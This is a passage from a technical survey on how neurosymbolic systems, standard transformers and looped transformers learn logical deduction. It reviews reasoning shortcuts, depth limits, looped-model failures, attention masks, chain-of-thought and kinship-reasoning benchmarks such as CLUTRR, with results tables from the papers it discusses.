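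A few labels for the concepts themselves can have the same effect. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes shortcuts to training on only the final labels, and proposes a remedy based on prototypes, or typical examples of each concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between labellings that fit the data equally well. In the predecessor task, a label for one digit would be enough in principle, because reversing the order of the digits changes every digit.

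### Does differentiable logic prevent shortcuts?

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026), Takemura and Inoue test whether the type of logic layer matters. Their system, MatLP, stores propositional rules in matrices and uses the Łukasiewicz t-norm for AND. Each ground atom has its own number, so an error in a constraint can be traced directly to the outputs responsible. They compare MatLP with several other ways of joining networks to logic and average the results over ten runs.

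In the first test, the network gets no labels for the digit 6. It learns about sixes only from the constraint that if an image looks like a 9 after a half-turn, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this constraint without learning anything about sixes by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. All figures are percentages.

| System | Overall accuracy | Sixes recognised | Rotated sixes not called 9 |
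|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog (probabilistic grammar) | 97.0 | 97.7 | 35.0 |
| MatLP | 96.7 | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| NeurASP (logic solver) | 87.6 | 0 | 98.8 |
| DeepProbLog (probabilistic logic) | 87.2 | 0 | 93.7 |
| Semantic Loss (penalty for breaking constraints) | 76.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 60.5 | 7.8 | 99.6 |

MatLP clearly learned what a 6 looks like. But a rotated 6 should look like a 9, so a model that reads digits well would score low in the last column. MatLP's 77.7% there suggests that it partly used the shortcut too. When Takemura and Inoue hid the nines instead, MatLP recognised 65.6% of them and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

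The second test uses the digits 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can satisfy all four by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by misreading them as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and Inoue then add more sums.

| Sums added to the first four | Readings that fit | MatLP | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 |
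| 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 |
| 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 |
| all three | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the standard test images for these digits, and both wrong readings mislabel every 2, 3 and 4. The scores in the top row therefore match what a shortcut would give, so nearly every run must have ended in one. Explicit atoms did not protect MatLP from shortcuts when the sums did not determine the digits.

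The sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes all the ambiguity, because 0 is already known and the value of 2 then fixes 3 and 4. MatLP's errors in the next three rows must therefore come from training that failed to find the only solution. DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% in every row points to a failure in training or in the set-up. A shortcut cannot explain that score, because any reading that satisfies 0 + 0 = 0 gets the zeros right.

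Takemura and Inoue conclude that explicit atoms and continuous optimisation help against shortcuts. Their results support the narrower claim that the choice of system affects whether training finds a good solution when one is available. Only MatLP did well on both tests, although DeepStochLog was better at recognising the missing digit and NeurASP needed fewer sums.

### Keeping uncertainty until the answer

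Information can also disappear between the image and the logic. If a network assigns a 55% probability to one person and 45% to another but passes on only the likelier name, later deductions cannot recover the other. SoftReason (AbdAlmageed, July 2026) keeps both possibilities until it selects its final answer.

AbdAlmageed tests SoftReason on KVQA, where each question comes with a photograph of a named person and answering it requires one or more relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For each question, SoftReason works with up to 20 entities and 100 relations, and stores a value for every possible fact of the form relation(u,v), up to 40,000 values. A fixed image encoder supplies the features, and trainable layers turn them into the initial values.

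Each of three deduction rounds uses eight channels, which act as soft rules with two body atoms. A channel mixes the available relations into two new ones, B₁ and B₂, and then combines them over all m possible intermediate entities z:

C(u,v) = 1 − exp((1/m) Σ_z log(1 − B₁(u,z)·B₂(z,v)))

This formula is the probabilistic sum with an added factor of 1/m, which makes it closer to an average than to "there exists". For example, one intermediate entity at 0.9 and nineteen at 0 give only 0.11. The question determines how much each channel contributes to each relation, and SoftReason combines the results with the old values using the ordinary probabilistic sum. An extra loss term penalises any change that a fourth round would make, which should limit the double counting described earlier.

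SoftReason answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best listed baseline. It is hard to tell how much deduction contributed. The knowledge graph is available only during training, and a photograph does not show where somebody was born, so the network must have stored such facts in its weights. Accuracy was higher on questions with two relations (98.2%) than on those with one (93.2%), and the test had no questions with three. AbdAlmageed does not test a version without the deduction rounds.

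### A small logic network against transformers

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, November 2026) presents Slot-DWN, a network that uses no named concepts. It first separates the image into objects with an encoder trained to reconstruct images without labels. It then turns each number in an object's vector into bits by comparing it with a list of thresholds. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the number 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.

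The next layer compares objects in pairs. Each of its small lookup tables receives one bit from the first object and the corresponding bit from the second, and the same tables are used for every pair. Further layers of lookup tables process the results, and the final score is the number of ones in the output. Slot-DWN builds in the assumption that the same comparisons apply to all objects, but it has no variables, recursive rules or rounds of forward chaining.

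This helps when training includes few different objects. The tasks below use 100 shapes, most of which appear only in the test. OCRA is a transformer that also uses separated objects.

| Task | Shapes in training | Slot-DWN | OCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two shapes the same? | 5 | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| Are two shapes the same? | 2 | 85.3 | 66.5 |
| Which of three shapes is missing? | 5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
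| Which of three shapes is missing? | 4 | 72.1 | 65.6 |

Slot-DWN can also learn from few images. After 100 training examples, it found the one rotated object among three panels 92.6% of the time. OCRA did so 56.5% of the time, and Slot-Abstractor, another transformer-based network, 34.8%, barely better than guessing.

The advantage disappears on a harder set of puzzles, where the network must complete a three-by-three grid by finding up to three relations. Say Eren and colleagues trained the networks on simple geometric shapes and tested them on those and on unseen shapes, such as stars and card suits. Each table cell gives accuracy on familiar shapes, then on unseen ones.

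| Relations per puzzle | Slot-DWN | OCRA | Slot-Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 → 83.8 | 98.3 → 87.5 | 99.5 → 92.3 |
| 2 | 84.7 → 75.9 | 88.5 → 79.1 | 92.1 → 80.0 |
| 3 | 80.3 → 70.4 | 84.8 → 76.9 | 88.3 → 78.3 |

All three networks lose between nine and ten points on average, and Slot-DWN starts from the lowest accuracy. Its logic also depends heavily on the encoder. On the missing-shape task, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 60.8% with an encoder that does not separate objects, but only to 75.1% without the layer that compares pairs. The logic needs 0.7 million operations per puzzle, against 274 million for Slot-Abstractor's reasoning stage. However, each network first needs about 13.6 billion operations to encode the image, so Slot-DWN uses only around 2% fewer operations in total.

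### Logic without derivatives

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable. Training requires calculating how the answer's probability changes with the network's outputs, and a program can do this without differentiating the logic.

Suppose two images have the label "sum = 5". The network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being 2 and 0.4 of being 3. It gives the second 0.7 for 3, 0.1 for 2 and 0.2 for 8. An ordinary program, with no derivatives, finds that only (2,3) and (3,2) add up to 5. If the two readings are independent, the probability of the right answer is

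0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

The derivative of this expression with respect to the 0.6 is 0.7. The program that checked the sums can be a solver, a database or any other yes-or-no procedure. DPNL, one of the methods Marra and colleagues describe, uses such a procedure to guide its search for the relevant combinations.

EM-NeSy instead turns the result into training labels. The combination (2,3) accounts for 0.42 of the 0.46, or 91%, so the first image gets the soft label "2 with probability 0.91, 3 with probability 0.09". With exact inference, training on these labels gives the same gradient as the direct calculation. Abductive learning revises the network's facts until they agree with the rules and the observed answer, then trains the network on the revised facts.

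None of these methods removes shortcuts by itself. If the reversed digits and the correct ones give the same answers, they also give the labels the same probability, however the system calculates it.

Differentiable forward chaining still has the practical advantage of needing less computation. One forward and one backward pass give all the gradients, and graphics processors can handle many images at once. Exact inference may have to consider a huge number of combinations, since ten images of digits have ten billion possible readings. Marra and colleagues point out that solvers can often exploit the structure of a problem or stop early with guaranteed bounds, but exact inference remains hard in the worst case, and approximations can distort the training signal.

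It also makes the rules and the facts easier to learn together, since the same backward pass can adjust both. A solver could treat the choice of rule as another uncertain fact, but it would then have to search over combinations of rules as well as readings of the images.

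## How standard and looped transformers carry out deduction

The systems described so far either build deduction into a network or attach a solver to it. A standard transformer has no built-in deduction or solver, but it can learn some deduction from examples. Its fixed number of layers limits how much deduction it can do in a single pass, before it outputs any text.

### Why a fixed stack of layers runs out

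Horn deduction is easy for an ordinary computer, which needs time proportional to the total length of the facts and rules. It is also P-complete, meaning that any problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into a Horn deduction problem. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are inherently sequential, so adding parallel processors cannot make up for too few successive steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers processes all tokens at once and takes no more successive steps on a long problem than on a short one. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) points out that such a transformer cannot solve Horn problems of every size in one pass if the common belief is right and its numbers have limited precision.

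That result gives no limit for any particular model. To get one, Vompa and Tammet assume that each layer can make one pass over the whole problem, applying every rule whose body is already true. Given the fact a and the rules b ← a and c ← a, b, the first layer derives b, and only then can the second derive c, which depends on b. Under this assumption, a model needs at least as many layers as the proof has steps.

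Layers could get round this by combining rules as well as facts. From b ← a, c ← b, d ← c and e ← d, one layer could derive c ← a and e ← c, and the next could derive e ← a. This is the same doubling that shortened the path program, and it covers eight steps in three layers. But it is only practical if rules have one body atom. If every rule has three, a combined rule can have 9 body atoms when it covers two steps, 81 when it covers four, and 6,561 when it covers eight.

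### Removing the shortcuts

A model can score highly on such problems without deduction. In 2022, Honghua Zhang and colleagues found that BERT had learned statistical cues instead of deduction, and did badly when the problems came from a different generator. Such cues are hard to avoid. In randomly generated problems, an atom that occurs often is more likely to be provable because more rules have it as their conclusion.

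Vompa and Tammet use the same generators but try to remove the cues. Each problem lists facts and rules over up to 30 propositional atoms, and the model must decide whether a given atom is provable. Rules have one to three body atoms, and the training problems need at most six rounds of forward chaining. The models follow the design of Llama 3, an openly available language model, but the eight-layer version has only about 2.2 million weights. The atoms are bare symbols, and an extra label marks each one as a fact, a body atom, a head or the query.

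They balanced provable and unprovable problems at every depth, since unprovable ones would otherwise tend to run out of new conclusions early. They also paired each training problem with a near-copy that had the opposite answer, made for example by removing a rule the proof needed and adding a useless one with the same head. This cut the correlation between the answer and the number of times the query occurs from 0.43 to 0.08. They trained on problems with randomly drawn rules and also tested on problems with a different, layered structure.

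Two further changes helped the models learn. First, every token in the problem could attend to every other, including later ones. Second, the models were trained jointly to give the answer directly and to write out a forward-chaining derivation. Neither output could attend to the other, so the models had to produce the direct answer in a single pass.

### What more layers achieve

The table gives accuracy on the layered problems, where guessing scores 50%.

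| Layers | Direct answer, depth up to 6 | Direct answer, depth 7–12 | Written out, depth up to 6 | Written out, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 97.4 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 72.0 | 99.8 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

With 48 or more layers, direct answers were at most one percentage point behind written-out ones at each training depth. On deeper problems, they improved a lot but stayed behind. Adding layers also worked better than widening them. Quadrupling the number of attention heads raised the eight-layer model's score from 85.7% to 90.6%, while doubling the number of layers raised it to 96.6%.

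Having too few layers explains only some of the failures. At one step per layer, 16 layers are enough for 12 steps, yet the 16-layer model scored 60.3% on the deeper problems. A likely reason is that each layer has its own weights. The training problems needed at most six rounds of deduction, so training didn't teach the later layers to perform a seventh.

Transformers can sometimes solve problems whose proofs have more steps than the model has layers. On randomly generated problems of depth six, a four-layer model scored 92% when every rule had one body atom and 60% when every rule had three. An eight-layer model scored 95% and 81%. We would expect this if shallow models combine rules where they can. But a two-layer model also scored 85% on the one-atom problems, and doubling the number of steps with each layer covers only four steps in two layers, so some of its answers probably came from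 statistical cues.

Extra depth did not help models trained without written derivations. When Vompa and Tammet trained models on direct answers alone, the eight-layer model scored 65.6% on layered problems at the training depths and the 32-layer model scored 61.6%. The deep models that deduced well in one pass had learned forward chaining from step-by-step derivations in their training data, whereas ∂ILP has the procedure built into its architecture.

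### Repetition without logic

A looped transformer passes its input through one block of layers, then repeatedly feeds the output back into the same block. This design adds only one of the six assumptions that make up a logical inductive bias, that every round applies the same step. It has no rules, no logical operators and no store of facts about pairs, so it is a good test of what repetition can do alone. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), uses the term "effective depth" for the total number of layers applied across all rounds. A four-layer block that runs eight times has an effective depth of 32 layers but the weights of only four.

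In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested such models on facts stored in their weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Standard transformers tend to look up the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. If training has stored the second fact only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it.

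The first experiment tests compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known facts in new ways. The models learned 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with questions that combine two facts. One in twenty facts never appeared in a combined question during training, and each test question combined two of these. A standard eight-layer transformer answered none of the test questions, however long it trained. A four-layer block that ran twice, which takes the same amount of computation, learned to answer them and converged after about 7,000 passes through the training data. Running the block four times reduced this to about 2,000 passes. The looped models first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that had each appeared in other combined questions, and only much later answered the test questions. Sharing weights helped because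 it made the same stored facts available in every loop.

The second experiment measures depth generalisation. Each question names an entity and a chain of relations to follow, and each relation is one "hop". Kohli and colleagues started with short chains and added one hop whenever a model reached 95% accuracy. In one set of runs, each model trained on chains up to the longest it could learn. In another, all models trained on chains of up to 12 hops.

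| Loops in training | Longest training chain | Longest test chain solved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |
| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |

The looped models reached these lengths only when they ran for more loops than in training. With the same number of loops as in training, they too struggled beyond their training depth. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit from extra loops. Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not generalise beyond their training depths.

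An earlier version of this test gave much better but misleading results. Models trained on questions of up to 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop questions. When Kohli and colleagues replaced the model's internal vectors one at a time on a 60-hop question, only those near the end of the chain affected the answer. In that data, the last few relations nearly determined the final entity, whatever the starting point. The team then rebuilt the data so that each relation maps different entities to different entities, which makes every hop matter. The table above comes from the rebuilt data.

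### Where the loops break down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal computations of two kinds of looped transformer. Both have a three-layer block and were trained on chains of up to 11 hops. One runs for as many loops as there are entity and relation tokens in the question, and receives the question again in every loop. The other follows Kohli and colleagues' design, running for a random number of loops in training and receiving the question only at the start.

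| Hops in test | Loops matched to length | Random loops in training |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The right-hand column is generous, because Liang and colleagues chose the best number of loops for each length after seeing the results.

The matched-loop model learns something like a lifted rule. It keeps the current entity at the answer position, and its attention moves one relation along the chain per loop. When Liang and colleagues swapped in the current entity from a different question, the model applied the next relation in the original question to the new entity. At hop 14, three hops beyond anything in training, it did so in 95.2% of cases. The learned step therefore works for entities and positions that never occurred together.

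Each step must become less reliable on questions with more hops. The model's score of 70.3% after 19 hops corresponds to an error rate of about 1.8% per hop. At that rate it would still answer 58% of 29-hop questions correctly, but it got almost none right.

The model fails on long deductions partly because the question itself is long. Liang and colleagues compared pairs of questions with the same starting entity and the same first 19 relations, where one question continued for another ten. The correct intermediate entities for hops 12 to 19 were therefore the same in both, but the model found them 84.0% of the time in the shorter question and only 5.5% of the time in the longer one. Copying the vector at the answer position from the shorter run into the longer one just before each hop raised accuracy to 83.6%. The ten extra relations, which the model did not yet need, had corrupted its record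 of where it was in the chain.

The random-loop model has a different weakness. It stores each intermediate entity as a vector at the position of the relation that produced it, and further loops alter that vector. In one test, the model could no longer use an older vector to find the next entity, although the vector still identified its own entity in 96.9% of cases. The probability of the right next entity fell from 0.65 with a fresh vector to 0.04 with the older one.

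Exact forward chaining has neither problem, since a fact derived in round 2 is still there and just as usable in round 20. Looped transformers overwrite their vectors in every loop and have no reliable way to recover. On 29-hop questions, the matched-loop model made errors in all 64 test runs. A correct entity reappeared later in 22 of them, but no run then stayed correct to the end.

Extra loops can also make a correct answer wrong. Kohli and colleagues found that the margin by which the model favours the right entity over its closest rival grows for a while and then shrinks, an effect known as overthinking. Longer chains start with a smaller margin, so a smaller drop is enough to make the answer wrong. Training with random numbers of loops slowed the decline, but supplying the question again in every loop did not eliminate it. They got better results by stopping the model once its answer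 was stable and confident. LatentGamma, which has built-in logic, also works for only a limited number of rounds, though for a different reason.

A network can also answer correctly on longer chains without computing every step. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks repeatedly replaces a number s with s·x + 1 modulo 50, where x comes from the input. If x is 10, both 3 and 8 lead to 31, so a network can get the next number right without distinguishing 3 from 8. The matched-loop model generalised to longer inputs for all the composite moduli they tried, where such merging is possible, but for only one of three primes. With modulus 50, they could recover the early intermediate numbers only weakly from the model's vectors.

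Looping can still improve accuracy at the training depths. Vompa and Tammet also trained a single layer that runs eight times. With a feed-forward network in the layer, it scored 95.9% on layered problems at those depths, against 89.1% for eight separate layers. On deeper problems, both scored 63.4%. Vompa and Tammet did not try more than eight loops, which is probably too few, because Kohli and colleagues' models needed extra loops to solve deeper problems.

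In language models, the benefit of looping depends on the task. Le and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Saunshi and colleagues compared a 12-layer block run twice with a standard 24-layer transformer, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems and the standard one 29.3%. But the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). This may be because it has half as many separate layers in which to store facts.

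### Telling attention which tokens belong together

Designers can also build in knowledge of which parts of the input should interact. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attention mask that adds log σ(Mᵢⱼ) to the score between tokens i and j before the softmax. A large positive Mᵢⱼ leaves the score almost unchanged, and a very negative one nearly blocks the connection. The mask in a text generator, by contrast, blocks all later tokens. The designers choose the starting values of M, and training can adjust them.

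The simplest task is to multiply two inputs that are each 1 or −1. The transformer sees three of the four combinations in training and must predict the product for the fourth.

| x | y | Right answer, x·y | Simpler rule, x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (not in training) | 1 | −3 |

Both rules fit the training data, much as two programs fitted the ten Buzz examples. A standard transformer learns the sum, which doesn't require multiplying inputs, and gets the fourth case wrong. With the right mask, the transformer answers that case correctly. The next table gives accuracy on unseen inputs for this task and two others, averaged over five runs.

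| Task | Standard transformer | Random mask | Task-specific mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of products of three neighbouring inputs | 4.1 | 0.9 | 99.2 |
| Majority of three inputs | 60.1 | 60.0 | 100 |

The random mask has as many extra weights, so the improvement comes from the pattern in the mask. The pattern also has to remain throughout training. When Ma and colleagues set the initial query and key weights to produce the same attention pattern, training largely erased it, and accuracy on the two-input product stayed at zero. On a fourth task, with numerical answers, the right mask cut the error on unseen inputs by almost two thirds but did not solve the task.

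The mask also reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic. After training on 4,000 of the million possible sums of two three-digit numbers, the standard transformer answered 1.0% of the remaining sums correctly, while the masked one answered 60.4% correctly.

These results show that a small change in architecture can make a transformer learn the right rule instead of a simpler wrong one. But Ma and colleagues knew the right rule when they designed each mask, and for the majority task they deliberately suppressed the interactions that the wrong rule uses. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming an oracle. In this respect the mask resembles a program template in ∂ILP. The Boolean tests also use new combinations of inputs of a fixed length, so they measure compositional generalisation but not performance on longer deductions.

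### Ranking without chaining

A network can sometimes reach the conclusions of a rule without applying it. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, using transitive inference, a standard task in psychology. Seven images have a hidden order from A, the largest, to G. The network trains only on neighbouring pairs, such as B and C, and is tested on other pairs, such as B and E. A logic program would need the rule larger(X,Y) ← larger(X,Z), larger(Z,Y).

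In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training, so a small two-layer transformer could store it in its weights. It answered above chance for non-neighbours at every distance, and did better the further apart the images were in the order. Chaining would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because distant pairs need more steps. The network had in effect placed the images along a line, so it could compare two images in one step, and those furthest apart were the easiest to distinguish.

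Scoring each object works for rankings but not for relations in general. If a graph's only edges are a→b and a→c, there is no path from b to c or from c to b. Scores cannot express this if a higher score always means that a path exists, unless b and c have exactly the same score.

In the other version, every training sequence had a new order and listed all neighbouring pairs with their labels. The transformer learned to find the matching pair in its input and copy the label. It showed no transitive inference, and it succeeded on non-neighbours only when the question included A or G, which it could recognise as the ends of the order. It could learn to answer questions about non-neighbours if training included them. The failure therefore came from which of the solutions that fit the data it tended to learn, since questions about neighbours can be answered without knowing whether the relation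 is transitive.

Pretraining the same kind of network to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input changed that preference, and the network then made transitive inferences from neighbouring pairs. Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large language models, which had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning. Six of them did better when prompted to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was largest when the stated order contradicted common knowledge, such as a goldfish being larger than a whale, so that the models could not rely on stored facts.

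### The text as the store of facts

A language model can overcome the limits of a single pass by writing down what it derives, often called chain-of-thought reasoning. If asked whether path(a,d) holds in the four-object graph, it might write "path c d", then "path b d", then "path a d". The model runs all its layers again for each new token, and each pass can attend to everything already written. The text therefore serves as the set S in forward chaining, and each new line is the result of applying a rule to facts in S.

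Writing out its steps gives a standard transformer much of what it lacks in a single pass. Every step uses the same weights, and each line stays in the text once written. The stored facts are also discrete, since a token is either "d" or some other token, so a fact from the first line is as exact at line 29 as when the model wrote it. Of these advantages, a looped transformer has only the shared weights, because its intermediate results remain in vectors that change with every loop. Le and colleagues describe a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a looped transformer can reproduce m written reasoning steps in m loops, but the network in the proof also needs m extra token positions to store the results.

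Writing out a deduction line by line is slower than forward chaining, which derives every available conclusion in each round. For a chain of ten edges, forward chaining finds all 55 paths in ten rounds, whereas a written derivation needs a separate line for each path it uses. In Vompa and Tammet's training data, derivations of provable atoms stop as soon as they reach the query. To show that an atom is unprovable, the model has to write down everything that can be proved.

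A wrong line also stays in the text, where later steps may build on it. Vompa and Tammet counted the conclusions in the written derivations that did not follow and those that the model missed. Unsupported conclusions were more common until the researchers added the near-copies with opposite answers, which made the two errors about equally common.

Writing out its reasoning helped the eight-layer model solve deeper problems, but less so when the problems were also larger. On layered problems at the training depth and size, the model scored 97.4%. It still scored 87.1% at depths of 7 to 12, and 88.2% when the limit on atoms rose from 30 to 60. With both changes, the score fell to 60.8%, and using 128 layers raised it only to 83.0%. Each written step still depends on attention finding the right rule and facts, which gets harder as the problem and the derivation grow.

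General-purpose models also do much better when they write out their reasoning than when they answer directly. Vompa and Tammet gave the layered problems to several openly available language models with about 30 billion parameters. When answering directly, the models did no better than guessing from depth two onwards. Qwen 3 stayed above 90% up to depth six when it could write out its reasoning.

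### Proofs that another program checks

Nothing guarantees that written reasoning is valid, but a separate program can check it if the model writes in a formal language. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a proof is an expression, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the stated rules. Suppose *base* and *step* are the names of the two path rules, and *ab*, *bc* and *cd* are the three edges of the example graph. A proof of path(a,d) is then:

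```
step ab (step bc (base cd))
```

Lean checks that base cd proves path(c,d), that adding bc gives path(b,d), and that adding ab gives path(a,d). If the model swaps bc and cd, the steps no longer connect, so Lean rejects the proof.

By late 2026, general-purpose models had written Lean-checked proofs of previously open mathematical problems. These proofs show that models, together with whatever tools they used, can produce long and fully valid deductions. They reveal little about whether built-in logic helps, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their full architectures, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model loops its layers or combines pairs of tokens as FOLNet does.

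Lean also checks only the finished proof. A model may make hundreds of invalid attempts before one passes, so an accepted proof doesn't show how often the model's own steps are valid. The guarantee of correctness comes from exact rules outside the network, which apply to any objects and to proofs of any length. Machine-checked proofs are therefore a good argument for combining a network with a logical system, but not for building logic into the network's layers. To test whether built-in logic helps, researchers have to give the same problems to networks with known designs, and let either all of them or none of them use a checker.

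## Logical architectures and transformers on longer chains of relations

The family-tree tests for Neural Logic Machines enlarged the tree but kept the deduction the same length. In CLUTRR, the set of family stories that Chen used to test FOLNet, the deductions grow longer, from at most four relationships in training to ten in the test. Researchers have tested logical systems, graph networks and several relatives of the transformer on CLUTRR.

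### A three-link story

In *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) generate each problem from a set of kinship rules. Their program creates a random family, picks two relatives, and works backwards through the rules to find a chain of facts that implies how the two are related. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 short passages expressing one to three facts each, and the program joins them into longer stories.

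In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. If son(X,Y) means that Y is a son of X, the facts are son(brett,frank), brother(frank,boyd) and son(boyd,jim), and two rules are enough:

```
son(X,Y)      ← son(X,Z), brother(Z,Y)
grandson(X,Y) ← son(X,Z), son(Z,Y)
```

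Round 1 of forward chaining derives son(brett,boyd), and round 2 derives grandson(brett,jim). The models must learn the rules from solved examples. Names carry no information, because the program draws them at random and the experiments replace them with placeholders.

Some models read the story as text, while others receive its facts as a graph. On stories of two or three links, a graph attention network given the facts scored 100%. BERT, reading the text, scored 37%, and a version with a trainable recurrent network on top scored 67%. However, the test stories used passages that the models had not seen in training. When Sinha and colleagues used the same passages in training and testing, the text models became competitive with the graph network, although they still faced new combinations of relationships. Most of the gap therefore came from difficulty in reading the passages rather than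 in reasoning about the relationships.

The jump from 37% to 67% also suggests that BERT did badly partly because of how the experiment used it, which is another reason to discount FOLNet's lead. The comparisons below all use the graph version, so none of the models takes a story as input.

### Proving a relationship backwards

The first logical systems to take this test use backward chaining. In the neural theorem prover of Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, every predicate and every constant has a vector, and two symbols match to the degree exp(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. Suppose the question is whether grandpaOf(abe,bart) holds, and the system has the facts fatherOf(abe,homer) and parentOf(homer,bart) and this rule:

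```
grandfatherOf(X,Y) ← fatherOf(X,Z), parentOf(Z,Y)
```

Ordinary Prolog would fail to match grandpaOf with grandfatherOf because they are different symbols. Here, if their vectors are 0.1 apart, they match with a score of 0.90. A proof's score is the lowest of its match scores, so this proof scores 0.90, since all the other symbols match exactly. The final answer is the score of the best proof. To learn a rule, the system starts with a pattern supplied by the user, such as r(X,Y) ← s(X,Z), t(Z,Y), and training adjusts the vectors of r, s and t.

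The system tries every rule for every goal, so the number of proofs grows very quickly. To avoid circular proofs, Rocktäschel and Riedel also do not allow a proof to use the same rule twice, which limits the system on long chains. For example, proving path(a,d) in the four-object graph takes two uses of the recursive path rule, so their system could not prove it from the edges.

Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replace the fixed list of rules with small networks that generate a rule for each goal. In the simplest version of their conditional theorem prover (CTP), the network takes the vector x of the goal's predicate and computes a vector for each of the rule's three predicates as Wx + b, with a separate W and b for each. The positions of the variables are fixed, as in the pattern above. The same networks then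 handle the new goals that the rule creates. On a dataset about relations between nations, the CTP generated two rules per goal, whereas the original prover went through sixty.

### Attention over three people

The Edge Transformer of Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, has no rules, but it keeps a vector x(i,j) for every ordered pair of objects. Each layer updates these vectors by triangular attention:

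new(i,j) = Σₗ α(i,l,j) · v(i,l,j)

α(i,l,j) = softmax over l of [ W_Q x(i,l) · W_K x(l,j) / √d ]

v(i,l,j) = V₁x(i,l) ⊙ V₂x(l,j)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To update the pair (Brett, Boyd), a layer assigns a weight to every possible intermediate person l. It can put most of the weight on Frank, whose pairs with Brett and Boyd encode "son" and "brother", and combine these into "son". The next layer can update (Brett, Jim) through Boyd.

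This form of attention corresponds closely to rules with two body atoms and one shared variable. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) attributes the Edge Transformer's expressive power to triangular attention and gives a formal argument that the model can generalise systematically. Like the earlier theorems about expressiveness, this argument does not show that training will find suitable weights.

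### A probability for every relationship

Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, use an approach that needs less computation. Their network, the EpiGNN, stores only how each person is related to the first person in the question, as a probability distribution over n basic relations. The first person starts with probability 1 on "identical", and everyone else starts with probability 1/n on each relation.

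Suppose a fact gives the relation r from person f to person e. If f's current distribution is (f₁, …, fₙ) and the distribution for r is (r₁, …, rₙ), then e receives the message

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is a learned distribution for relation i followed by relation j. In a simplified version with named relations, the network might give Boyd a probability of 0.8 of being Brett's son and 0.2 of being his nephew. Since Jim is Boyd's son, the message gives 0.8 to "grandson" and 0.2 to "nephew's son". In the real network the basic relations have no names, and several small distributions together describe each relationship. If a person receives several messages, the network combines them by taking the minimum or the product for each relation, and rescales the result to sum to one.

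All nine rounds use the same weights. With the CLUTRR settings, Khalid and Schockaert's formula for the network's size gives about 5,500 parameters. The network also runs nine rounds on short training chains, so it has to learn to keep a correct answer through extra rounds, which many looped transformers fail to do.

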